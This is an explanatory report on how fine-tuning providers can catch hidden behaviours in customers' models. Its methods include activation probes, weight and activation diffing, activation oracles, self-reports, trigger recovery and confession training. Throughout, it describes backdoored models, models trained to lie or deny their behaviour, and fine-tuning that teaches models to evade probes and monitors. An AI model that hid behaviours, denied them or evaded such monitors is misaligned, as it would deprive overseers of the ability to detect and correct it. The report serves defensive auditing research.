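Google has deployed probes in Gemini, a service with many users. Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complex probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier of the requests.

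| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks that use known tricks to get past safeguards | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over every token. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 99,900 ordinary ones score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short harmful passage can still raise the score.

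Even that probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues got better overall results by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, also found that combining a linear probe with a separate classifier improved robustness and reduced costs. This may help less with encoded requests, which the second model may be unable to decode.

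Harmless variation in wording can also affect a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors cause a large shift in activations at the misspelled token, and that the shift fades over the following tokens. A probe that reads only the last token should therefore be most vulnerable to a mistake near the end of the request. The paper also cites earlier work in which deliberate misspellings of harmful words reduced probes' accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

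### Customers who try to defeat the probe

A customer who wants to hide a behaviour will probably try to evade the probe too. CIFR does not test its probes against such attempts. The probes were also not trained on the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe, in which each training row and each later request looks harmless on its own.

Other tests give mixed results. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every example of two kinds of adapted attack, but only 65% of attacks the researchers had selected for their low probe scores. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to lower the scores of probes not used in its training, though they used a training objective that ordinary fine-tuning services do not offer. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*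 (2026) also reports that evasion carried over to new monitors.

Shire and Kim considered an attacker who controls the model update itself and so has more power than a fine-tuning customer. The attacker targeted three kinds of harm and reduced detection of one of them in three of five attempts. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the problem, but AUROC and a check on the false-alarm rate did not. A provider should therefore keep such a test set and run it on every fine-tuned model, even if the threshold looks correct on harmless prompts.

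The provider can also make evasion harder by keeping the probe and its scores secret, because a customer who never learns which requests the probe flagged has much less information about how to evade it. But blocking a request reveals that it was flagged, so secrecy works better if the provider reviews the account later instead of refusing at once.

### Behaviours that request probes miss

A probe on requests can catch a customer who sends an encoded request for something harmful. It is much less suited to detecting a backdoor that makes the model write insecure programs when an innocent user happens to include the trigger, because the request itself is harmless. To detect that kind of backdoor, the probe has to read the reply too.

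*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations while the model works as an agent. It scores the work in short chunks, so it can flag harmful help as it happens and stop flagging once the model refuses. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new transcripts. However, it finds only the kind of harm in its training examples, which is help with cyberattacks. Such a probe would be unlikely to detect that a model quietly favours one company's products.

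Probes also catch problems late, once the model is in use. A probe may flag nothing only because nobody has sent the right prompt yet, so the absence of a flag does not show that the model was safe to release. The provider could get an earlier warning by running the customer's training rows through the fine-tuned model, which can by then read any encoded text they contain. Youstra and colleagues suggest that providers could use the probe's scores to reject whole datasets, but they report probe results only for individual prompts.

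A provider can also use Cao and colleagues' probes at the start of the answer to check a model before release, without generating any replies. Within each family of fine-tunes, refusals had weakened more in models where the gap the probes measured between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk more, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the check uses plain harmful requests, so it could miss a model trained on encoded data.

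## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A provider may not know what kind of harm to train a probe on. It can still compare the fine-tuned model with the original and study what changed, even if it does not understand the customer's data. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that programmers use to review updates. Anthropic points out that no programmer would read a million lines of code to approve an update when a diff tool can show the 50 that changed.

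Changes to a model's weights are harder to read than changes to code. Fine-tuning may slightly adjust millions of numbers, none of which means much on its own, so researchers need a way to turn the change into something a person can interpret.

Fine-tuning by honest customers also changes the model, so a difference is most useful when it involves something that the training rows do not mention. The provider learns nothing new if a file of recipes gives a model a bias towards cooking, but should investigate if a file of random numbers gives it a bias towards cats.

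### The strongest directions in a weight change

The most direct comparison subtracts each of the original model's weight matrices from the new version:

ΔW = W_new − W_original

A layer multiplies its incoming activations a by W, so fine-tuning changes the result by ΔW a. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate parts, from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and pushes the output along one direction u, with strength σ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

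Suppose ΔW has the rows (6, 8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by the input (0.6, 0.8) gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 1). The strengths are therefore 10 and 1, so most of the change is a response to the first input pattern. Dropping the weaker part leaves the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), which is nearly the same matrix.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the strongest directions to monitor a model as it runs. They take the top 20 output directions from two matrices in each layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they measure how closely each token's activations line up with each direction and record the highest and lowest values. Their method flags any later conversation in which a token's value falls outside these ranges, then widens the ranges to include it.

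Researchers tested the method on nine groups of backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight groups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of conversations with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger's words were common in the ordinary conversations. The method mistakenly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of the ordinary conversations.

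The false-alarm rate falls as the method processes more conversations. If n conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low along a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit drops below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The true rate may be much lower, since one odd conversation can set new highs or lows along many directions at once.

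However, the ordinary conversations were general chat, so specialist customers could set off more false alarms, as they could with probes. Zhong and Raghunathan's controlled tests covered backdoors and models made to forget a topic, but not harmless specialist models or encoded requests.

The method can find a backdoor only if some conversation contains the trigger. To use it before release, the provider would therefore again need to run the customer's training rows through the model.

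### Keeping only the strongest part

The decomposition can also help an auditor question a model that has learned to deny its behaviour. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest part of the change to each weight matrix and adds it to the original model. The auditor asks the resulting model 15 general questions about its unusual habits, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the answers.

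On the AuditBench models, this method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time when the behaviour came from invented documents, but only 18% to 38% when it came from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports the same pattern. On the models trained on conversations, which matter more to a provider, the method was no better than ordinary chat.

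One proposed explanation is that the strongest part of the change holds the behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to deny it. One part did dominate in most of the matrices, but nobody has confirmed what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues may also have made the two easier to separate when they built *AuditBench*, because they trained one adapter for the behaviour and another for the denials, then added them together. The two might be harder to separate if a customer trained both in a single job.

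The method also worked poorly on a model with 52 hidden biases. GPT-5 identified none of them with only the strongest part of each change, and three with the two or three strongest parts. All of these models were trained on readable text, and none was harmless, so the results do not show how well the method would work on encoded data or how often it would wrongly flag an honest customer.

### Translating a weight change into words

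*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured false alarms much more carefully. A script lists the words that the weight change affects most on a single page. A language model reads this page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then judges whether the fine-tuning did anything else that matters for security.

The experiment used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is narrow, about 1% to 4.5%, because so many models were trained separately, although they had all learned similar tasks.

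The description made a large difference. When it said the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models. A provider could ask every customer for a description and compare it with the result, but Bulut assumes the description is honest.

Fine-tuning services may well use adapters, and the method flagged none of the 48 backdoored ones. The same reviewer caught 41 of them when it instead read a list of words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to write on six example tasks. With that list, it also caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models without adapters. Running the two models therefore revealed more than reading their weights, even though the example tasks did not contain the trigger.

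Comparing the weights can sometimes reveal the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight change acts on each word in the vocabulary. The raw rankings are almost useless, because even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scores each word by how much its measurement exceeds its average across several harmless fine-tunes of the same model. The top-scoring word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

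Those models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Detection may be much harder in larger models. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Researchers have also proved that someone can build a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. A fine-tuning customer supplies only the data, and the provider's training procedure sets the weights, so the proofs do not rule out detection in this case.

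### Amplifying the change in next-word scores

Before choosing each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Fine-tuning can raise the score of a revealing word without making it likely enough to appear in a normal reply. An auditor can bring such words out by exaggerating the difference between the two models. In its simplest form, the new score is

s_amplified = s_new + α(s_new − s_original)

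where α sets the strength. Suppose that only two words are possible, and that the original model scores them 5 and 0 while the fine-tuned model scores them 5 and 2. The chance of the second word rises from 0.7% to 4.7%, so it would still rarely appear. With α = 2, its score becomes 6 while the other stays at 5, and its chance rises to 73%.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests adversarial decoding, a method of this kind, on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding did about as well as keeping only the strongest weight changes. It also worked when a reference model with a prompt about safety replaced the original model. The hidden behaviours again came from readable training data.

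Choosing α is difficult because the revealing words stay hidden if it is too small, and the model writes nonsense if it is too large. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) avoids the problem by generating no text. The method runs both models on ordinary web pages, lists the 100 words at each position whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and counts how often each word appears on the lists. About 1,000 pages, with 30 positions from each, are enough.

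They tried this on the open copy of the model with 52 biases. The most frequent words related to at least a third of the biases, although the model had been trained to hide them. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly, and one of the biases was a belief that AI systems that grade recipes prefer those with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. But an auditor could not infer this belief from the word alone, and a harmless model for a chocolate maker might produce the same word.

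The choice of text also matters. Spanish pages brought out words for colours, which pointed to a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. A provider could therefore use text that resembles the customer's data as well as ordinary web pages.

An option that needs less computation is to have a language model read the two models' replies and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this did about as well as a method based on internal features, but it missed a hidden assumption about gender that rarely affected the replies. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports that agents with access to both models were better at finding subtle changes than agents with access to one. On a model with a secret behaviour, though, the agents found real differences but not the secret. Fine-tuning has many side effects, and the largest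 change is not always the hidden behaviour.

### Traces of training on unrelated text

Activations can reveal what a model has learned even when its replies look normal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences to get a direction δ for that position.

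They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and looked at which words the model then predicted. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which made its answers resemble the training data.

A GPT-5 agent received these results for 33 fine-tuned models and could ask each model five questions. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

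The traces appear on unrelated text because the rows in a narrow file share a theme. If every row is about baking, the model can predict all of them slightly better by always shifting its activations towards baking. The file has no rows about other subjects, so training does not penalise the model for making the same shift on a page about football.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the original model's activations along δ and leaving everything else unchanged:

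h′ = h_new + [(h_original − h_new)·δ / ‖δ‖²] δ

In all three models tested, this worsened predictions on the training data. In two of them it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. In the third, it made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, but only about as much as restoring unrelated directions did.

This explanation also suggests that the traces should be weaker if the file includes ordinary text. A constant shift towards baking makes that text harder to predict, so training pushes the model to confine the shift to the right context. Mixing in even a little ordinary text made the traces much weaker, and with more of it the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The added text made some models learn the intended material less well but hardly affected others. Broad training on general conversation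 left few traces or none.

This is a serious limitation for a provider, because harmful rows will often be a small part of a larger file. Next-word scores may be a better guide then. When Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on mixed data, their method found more relevant words at every mixture they tried and helped an auditing agent more.

Most of the 33 models were trained on readable data, but one had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The agent identified this preference without prompting the model. Hadley and Gultepe had found no sign of the preferred animal in the original model's average activations on such numbers, so the trait may be much easier to detect after training. The agent's result is the most direct evidence that comparing models can reveal behaviour hidden in a training file, but it comes from one small model with a strong preference, trained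 on a file containing only such sequences.

There is less evidence on encoded data. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), probes recovered hidden content far more accurately from models that had learned to encode it in their replies than from the original models.

A different comparison might help separate a hidden behaviour from the harmless changes that fine-tuning also makes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then compares the two models. The second model should learn the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, including a customer's house style, but not a behaviour that the harmless text never triggers. The paper reports success in detecting backdoors, hidden abilities and censorship of particular topics.

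### Activation oracles

To build an activation oracle that can answer questions about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the original model. They write a question preceded by a few placeholder tokens, and after the second layer they add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

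h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by the length of v and multiplying by the length of h gives the added activation the same length as h. The oracle is trained on about a million examples, in which it uses only the activations to answer questions about a system prompt, classify text or predict nearby words. These activations all come from the original model, but the oracle can also read those of fine-tuned versions without further training, so a provider could use one oracle for many customers.

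Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to conceal information. When the secret was a word that the model gave hints about but never wrote, the oracle identified it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. In another test, the models followed coded instructions in the prompt without revealing them. The oracle described the instructions correctly 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier internal tool. This test resembles the problem of reading a customer's encoded requests, but the models had not learned harmful behaviour from encoded training data.

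An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations. For models that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, this generally helped an agent identify the subject of the training, but it did not usually help the agent recognise that something was wrong with the model. The method of Minder and colleagues scored about the same but needed adjusting for each model. These tests also used readable training data.

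The main problem is that an oracle's answers can be guesses. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and confidently made up details when asked for them. In some apparent successes, the oracle had reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that. With encoded text, such a reconstruction could still be useful if it recovered the decoded meaning, but recovering only the code would add nothing.

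*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, but the oracles still often made things up. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked the same question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases received an answer. Agreement also cannot correct an error that the oracle makes every time.

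Some of the oracles' poor results may come from badly chosen thresholds. On a test for flattery, one oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. A provider that asks an oracle yes-or-no questions should therefore use these scores and set the threshold using models it knows to be harmless.

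## Asking a fine-tuned model what it has learned

As well as using an activation oracle to answer questions about the fine-tuned model, the provider could ask the model itself how it behaves. The model's answer, called a self-report, is a statement that the provider can test. Getting one requires no access to the model's internals and no idea of what the customer's data teaches. The main weakness of self-reports is that a fluent answer may have nothing to do with what the model does.

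### Where an accurate answer can come from

A model can describe itself correctly by guessing from general knowledge. Most AI assistants are polite, so a model that calls itself polite will usually be right, and any other model could have made the same guess about it. A model can also describe itself correctly by reading its recent outputs. If it has just written three insecure programs, it can conclude from them that its code is insecure, as a human reviewer would.

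A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. To test for this, researchers rule out guessing by putting the same question to a model that has not had the training. They also ask the question in a new conversation, so that the model cannot read the answer from earlier messages. They can also train a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it may have privileged access.

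The source of a model's answer matters because two possible sources are little help in finding a hidden behaviour. The model can guess from general knowledge about AI assistants, but that knowledge does not include one customer's backdoor. It can also read its own harmful replies, but only after someone has elicited them.

### Behaviours that the data only demonstrates

*Tell me about yourself* (January 2025) showed that fine-tuned models can describe behaviours that their training data never describes. Jan Betley and colleagues trained some models on risky economic choices, some on cautious ones and others on insecure code, then asked the models about themselves without giving examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The models' answers described their new attitude to risk with significant accuracy, and a model trained on insecure code produced the sentence "The code I write is insecure."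 General knowledge cannot explain why the models trained on risky choices described themselves differently from those trained on cautious ones.

One likely explanation is that the original model already has an internal representation of traits such as recklessness, which it uses both to make choices and to describe people. Fine-tuning on risky choices strengthens that representation, which then also affects the model's answers about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports this view. It found that an adapter of rank 1 was enough to make a model describe its new behaviour. Such an adapter changes a layer's output for an input x by

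α (a·x) b

where a and b are trained vectors and α is the adapter's strength. The input affects the size and sign of the change, but the change always lies along b. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations reproduced the full effect. The vectors differed between subjects, though, so a provider can't look for one direction that reveals every learned behaviour.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how precise such self-reports can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total

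w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅

where o₁ to o₅ are the option's scores. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues worked out which weights the models had learned from their decisions on new options, and separately asked the models to state them.

The table shows the correlation between the stated weights and those that guided the models' decisions.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
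|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. Training on accurate reports also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers had not trained in, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

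These results rule out guessing and reading, but they do not show that the models examine their own decision-making. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, fine-tuning may have given the models a stored description of their preferences, which they retrieve when asked. A provider could use an accurate report in either case, but a customer might be able to overwrite a stored description without changing the behaviour it describes.

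### The dispute over privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of privileged access. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own future replies, such as whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same records. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In another comparison, a model predicting itself scored 49.4%, and a different model predicting it scored 36.6%.

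Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, and its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. This is encouraging for a provider, who needs the model's self-reports to reflect the customer's training. However, self-prediction failed on longer outputs and did not carry over to a test of sycophancy.

The models may have succeeded by working out the reply internally and then reporting one property of it. That would be privileged access, but it would not help an auditor find a trigger, because the auditor would already have to supply a prompt containing the trigger and could then read the model's reply directly.

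*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that one model may predict another badly because they differ in their training data and in how they learn, even if neither has any special access to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which each model's judgements of grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgements did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a similar failure, in which models estimated their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, no better than that of other models.

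Work from 2026 is still divided on whether models have special insight into their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were better guides to their behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the models could have drawn on their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which produce none.

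Privileged access therefore seems to exist for some tasks, but a provider cannot assume that it covers a particular hidden behaviour.

### Generic and flattering answers

Much of what models say about themselves describes AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating. They then asked each model how often it would behave in a given way under various conditions.

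When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. But when the models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" on those questions, the correlation was 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

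The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower their estimates by about 15 percentage points on evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure on any subject, although it sometimes did.

These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, who gave their models strong, unusual preferences. Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied ordinary released models, which may have less to report. But their results suggest that a provider should also ask the original model the same questions. The fine-tuned model's answer reveals almost nothing if both models claim to be honest and careful, but the provider has a reason to investigate if only the fine-tuned model describes itself as reckless.

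A fine-tuned model's description of itself can mislead. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data did not always describe themselves in line with their behaviour. Whether their descriptions matched their behaviour depended on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

### Backdoors and their triggers

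Betley and colleagues also questioned models with backdoors. The models' answers sometimes correctly indicated a backdoor even when the prompt did not contain the trigger, but by default the models could not output the trigger itself. A provider might hold a model back because of such an answer, but without the trigger it would have trouble confirming the backdoor or finding out what it does.

One reason a fine-tuned model may be unable to state its trigger is that fine-tuning trains it to write the responses, while the trigger is in the prompts. Nothing directly trains the model to write the trigger or to work backwards from the misbehaviour to its cause. Researchers call this difficulty with learning a relation in reverse the "reversal curse".

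A fine-tuned model that responds to a trigger may be unable to name that trigger when shown the response. A provider can counter this with reversal training, which adds copies of the fine-tuning rows with prompt and response swapped. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this helped in Betley and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers showed the model a harmful response, asked it to write a prompt that might have produced it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger.

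Shen and colleagues set a harder test, in which smaller models had to name the trigger without seeing a harmful response. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, dividing the number of elements found in both by the number found in either, so an exact match scored 1. Two models with ordinary backdoor training scored 0. After reversal training, they scored only 0.02 and 0.04, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses for each prompt.

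Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, and Shen and colleagues added it to other prompts and rewarded the model if the misbehaviour appeared. For five kinds of backdoor, the score for the best of five guesses rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1. They then used the recovered triggers to train the backdoors away. For one backdoor, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger fell from 79.4% to 4.7%.

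The method is at least partly a guided search, because the models received rewards for guesses that worked, although Shen and colleagues describe them as having become aware of their backdoors. The provider must also know what kind of misbehaviour to reward. The method could raise false alarms too, because some phrases may cause harmful replies in a model with no backdoor. In the experiment, the coding model found many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but were not the trigger.

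Having the model write the user's messages may be more productive than asking it about itself. This method revealed a trigger in *AuditBench*.

### General accounts and single judgements

A model may be unable to state a rule that it reliably follows. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five common ingredients in recipes. After training, it left out all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. A version trained with reinforcement learning named 0.07.

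Agarwal also asked the supervised model which ingredients it would use in a particular dish. Its answers correctly predicted whether it would leave out each of the five ingredients 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient. Adding a few examples in which the model described its own rule did not help it list the ingredients.

The recipe test may exaggerate the difference. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" may have trouble writing that it avoids garlic. Asking what it would put in one dish is also very close to asking for the recipe, so the model could answer well without having learned any general rule about its own behaviour.

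Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might be able to predict its reply to one prompt but not how often it behaves in a certain way across thousands of prompts. When the model processes a prompt, its activations can represent properties of the reply it is about to give. The rate depends on the model's weights, and the activations for any single prompt need not represent it.

Models do much better when they judge a single message, as the fine-tuned models on the CIFR benchmark did with encoded requests. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, models trained to lie could still recognise their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. In tests published by Anthropic, models fine-tuned to detect lies sometimes barely beat models that had only a prompt, and larger prompted models often did better.

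A provider could therefore ask the model to review each exchange after deployment, even if the model cannot usefully describe its own behaviour before release. Like a probe, this review finds a behaviour only after a prompt has triggered it.

### Models trained to deny

A customer who hides a behaviour can also train the model to deny it. This is the main objection to using self-reports for security, and experiments show that denial is easy to teach. The denial training in *AuditBench*, for example, cut the confession rate of one group of models from about 9% to 1%.

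Researchers have also built models that deny knowing a secret but use it in other answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to answer as if every user were a man, or as if every user were a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender.

The confession rates in *AuditBench* show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour. If each question independently had a 9% chance of producing a confession, 20 questions would produce at least one 85% of the time, but at 1% they would do so only 18% of the time. As with repeated audits, the real chances are probably lower, because a model that denies a behaviour once will often deny it again.

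A confession can be much stronger evidence than a denial, provided that harmless models rarely confess falsely. Confessions could be particularly useful when a customer has unknowingly bought poisoned data or accidentally made a model less safe, because the model may not have been trained to deny anything. The provider should still test for the behaviour the model describes, because models sometimes confess falsely, as they did with honesty steering in *AuditBench*.

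### Training models to confess

A provider can try to reverse denial training by teaching the model to be honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give some wrong answers to factual questions and then admit the errors when asked. They tested the model on four longer tasks, such as booking flights, in which the system prompt also contained a secret objective and an instruction not to reveal it.

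The original model always denied having a secret objective. After the training, the model's confessions distinguished conversations with a secret objective from those without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0% to 1%. F1 combines precision P with the detection rate D:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

The model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. This result did not change on three of the four tasks when Li and colleagues supplied an innocent cover story.

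The training had to include errors that the model made itself. When Li and colleagues put the wrong answers in the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. They suggest that training a model to give false answers first makes it less honest, so learning to admit them changes it more. After the full training, the model followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore have occurred because the model was less likely to follow the instruction to keep the secret.

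A more serious limitation for fine-tuning providers is that the secret was in the prompt, where the model could read it, whereas a behaviour learned through fine-tuning exists only in the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such behaviours, because a model may learn to pursue an objective without being able to describe it.

Some evidence comes from models that learned to lie through training. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings, which left more than a third of the answers dishonest.

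*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. During training, the confession was rewarded only for honesty and could not affect the reward for the main answer. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

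That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had broken instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake. It later argued that confessing to deliberate misbehaviour should be easier, because the model can readily give convincing evidence of what it did. That argument is less reassuring for hidden behaviours, because a model may carry them out without recognising that anything is wrong.

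Honesty training can fail for a similar reason. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a behaviour may likewise have lost any accurate description of it, in which case honesty training would not restore the description.

If the provider teaches a model to confess before offering it for fine-tuning, the customer's data can weaken that training. The provider can avoid this by waiting until the customer's job has finished and then teaching a copy of the fine-tuned model to confess. Introspection adapters make this practical because the provider can train one adapter in advance and add it to many customers' models.

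## Adapters trained to make models report their behaviour

To train a model to describe itself accurately, a provider needs examples of correct descriptions. These are hard to get for an ordinary model, because nobody knows everything it has learned. Researchers therefore fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, each to show a behaviour they have chosen, and then train a single adapter that makes every copy state its own behaviour. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on a customer's model whose behaviour nobody knows.

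### Diff interpretation tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach, which they called diff interpretation tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt contained a secret number. Without the number, each copy behaved normally. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies to make each one name its topic when asked, and tested it on the other 100.

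A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by its similarity to the true topic. Copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked directly without it. Guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the secret number and used it in all 20 questions. It also worked on copies with a different kind of trigger and on copies fine-tuned with larger adapters than those in its training set.

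Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned other copies, each on 100 invented news stories about a single event, and trained a second adapter to state the headline. Both adapters failed when the researchers swapped them.

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

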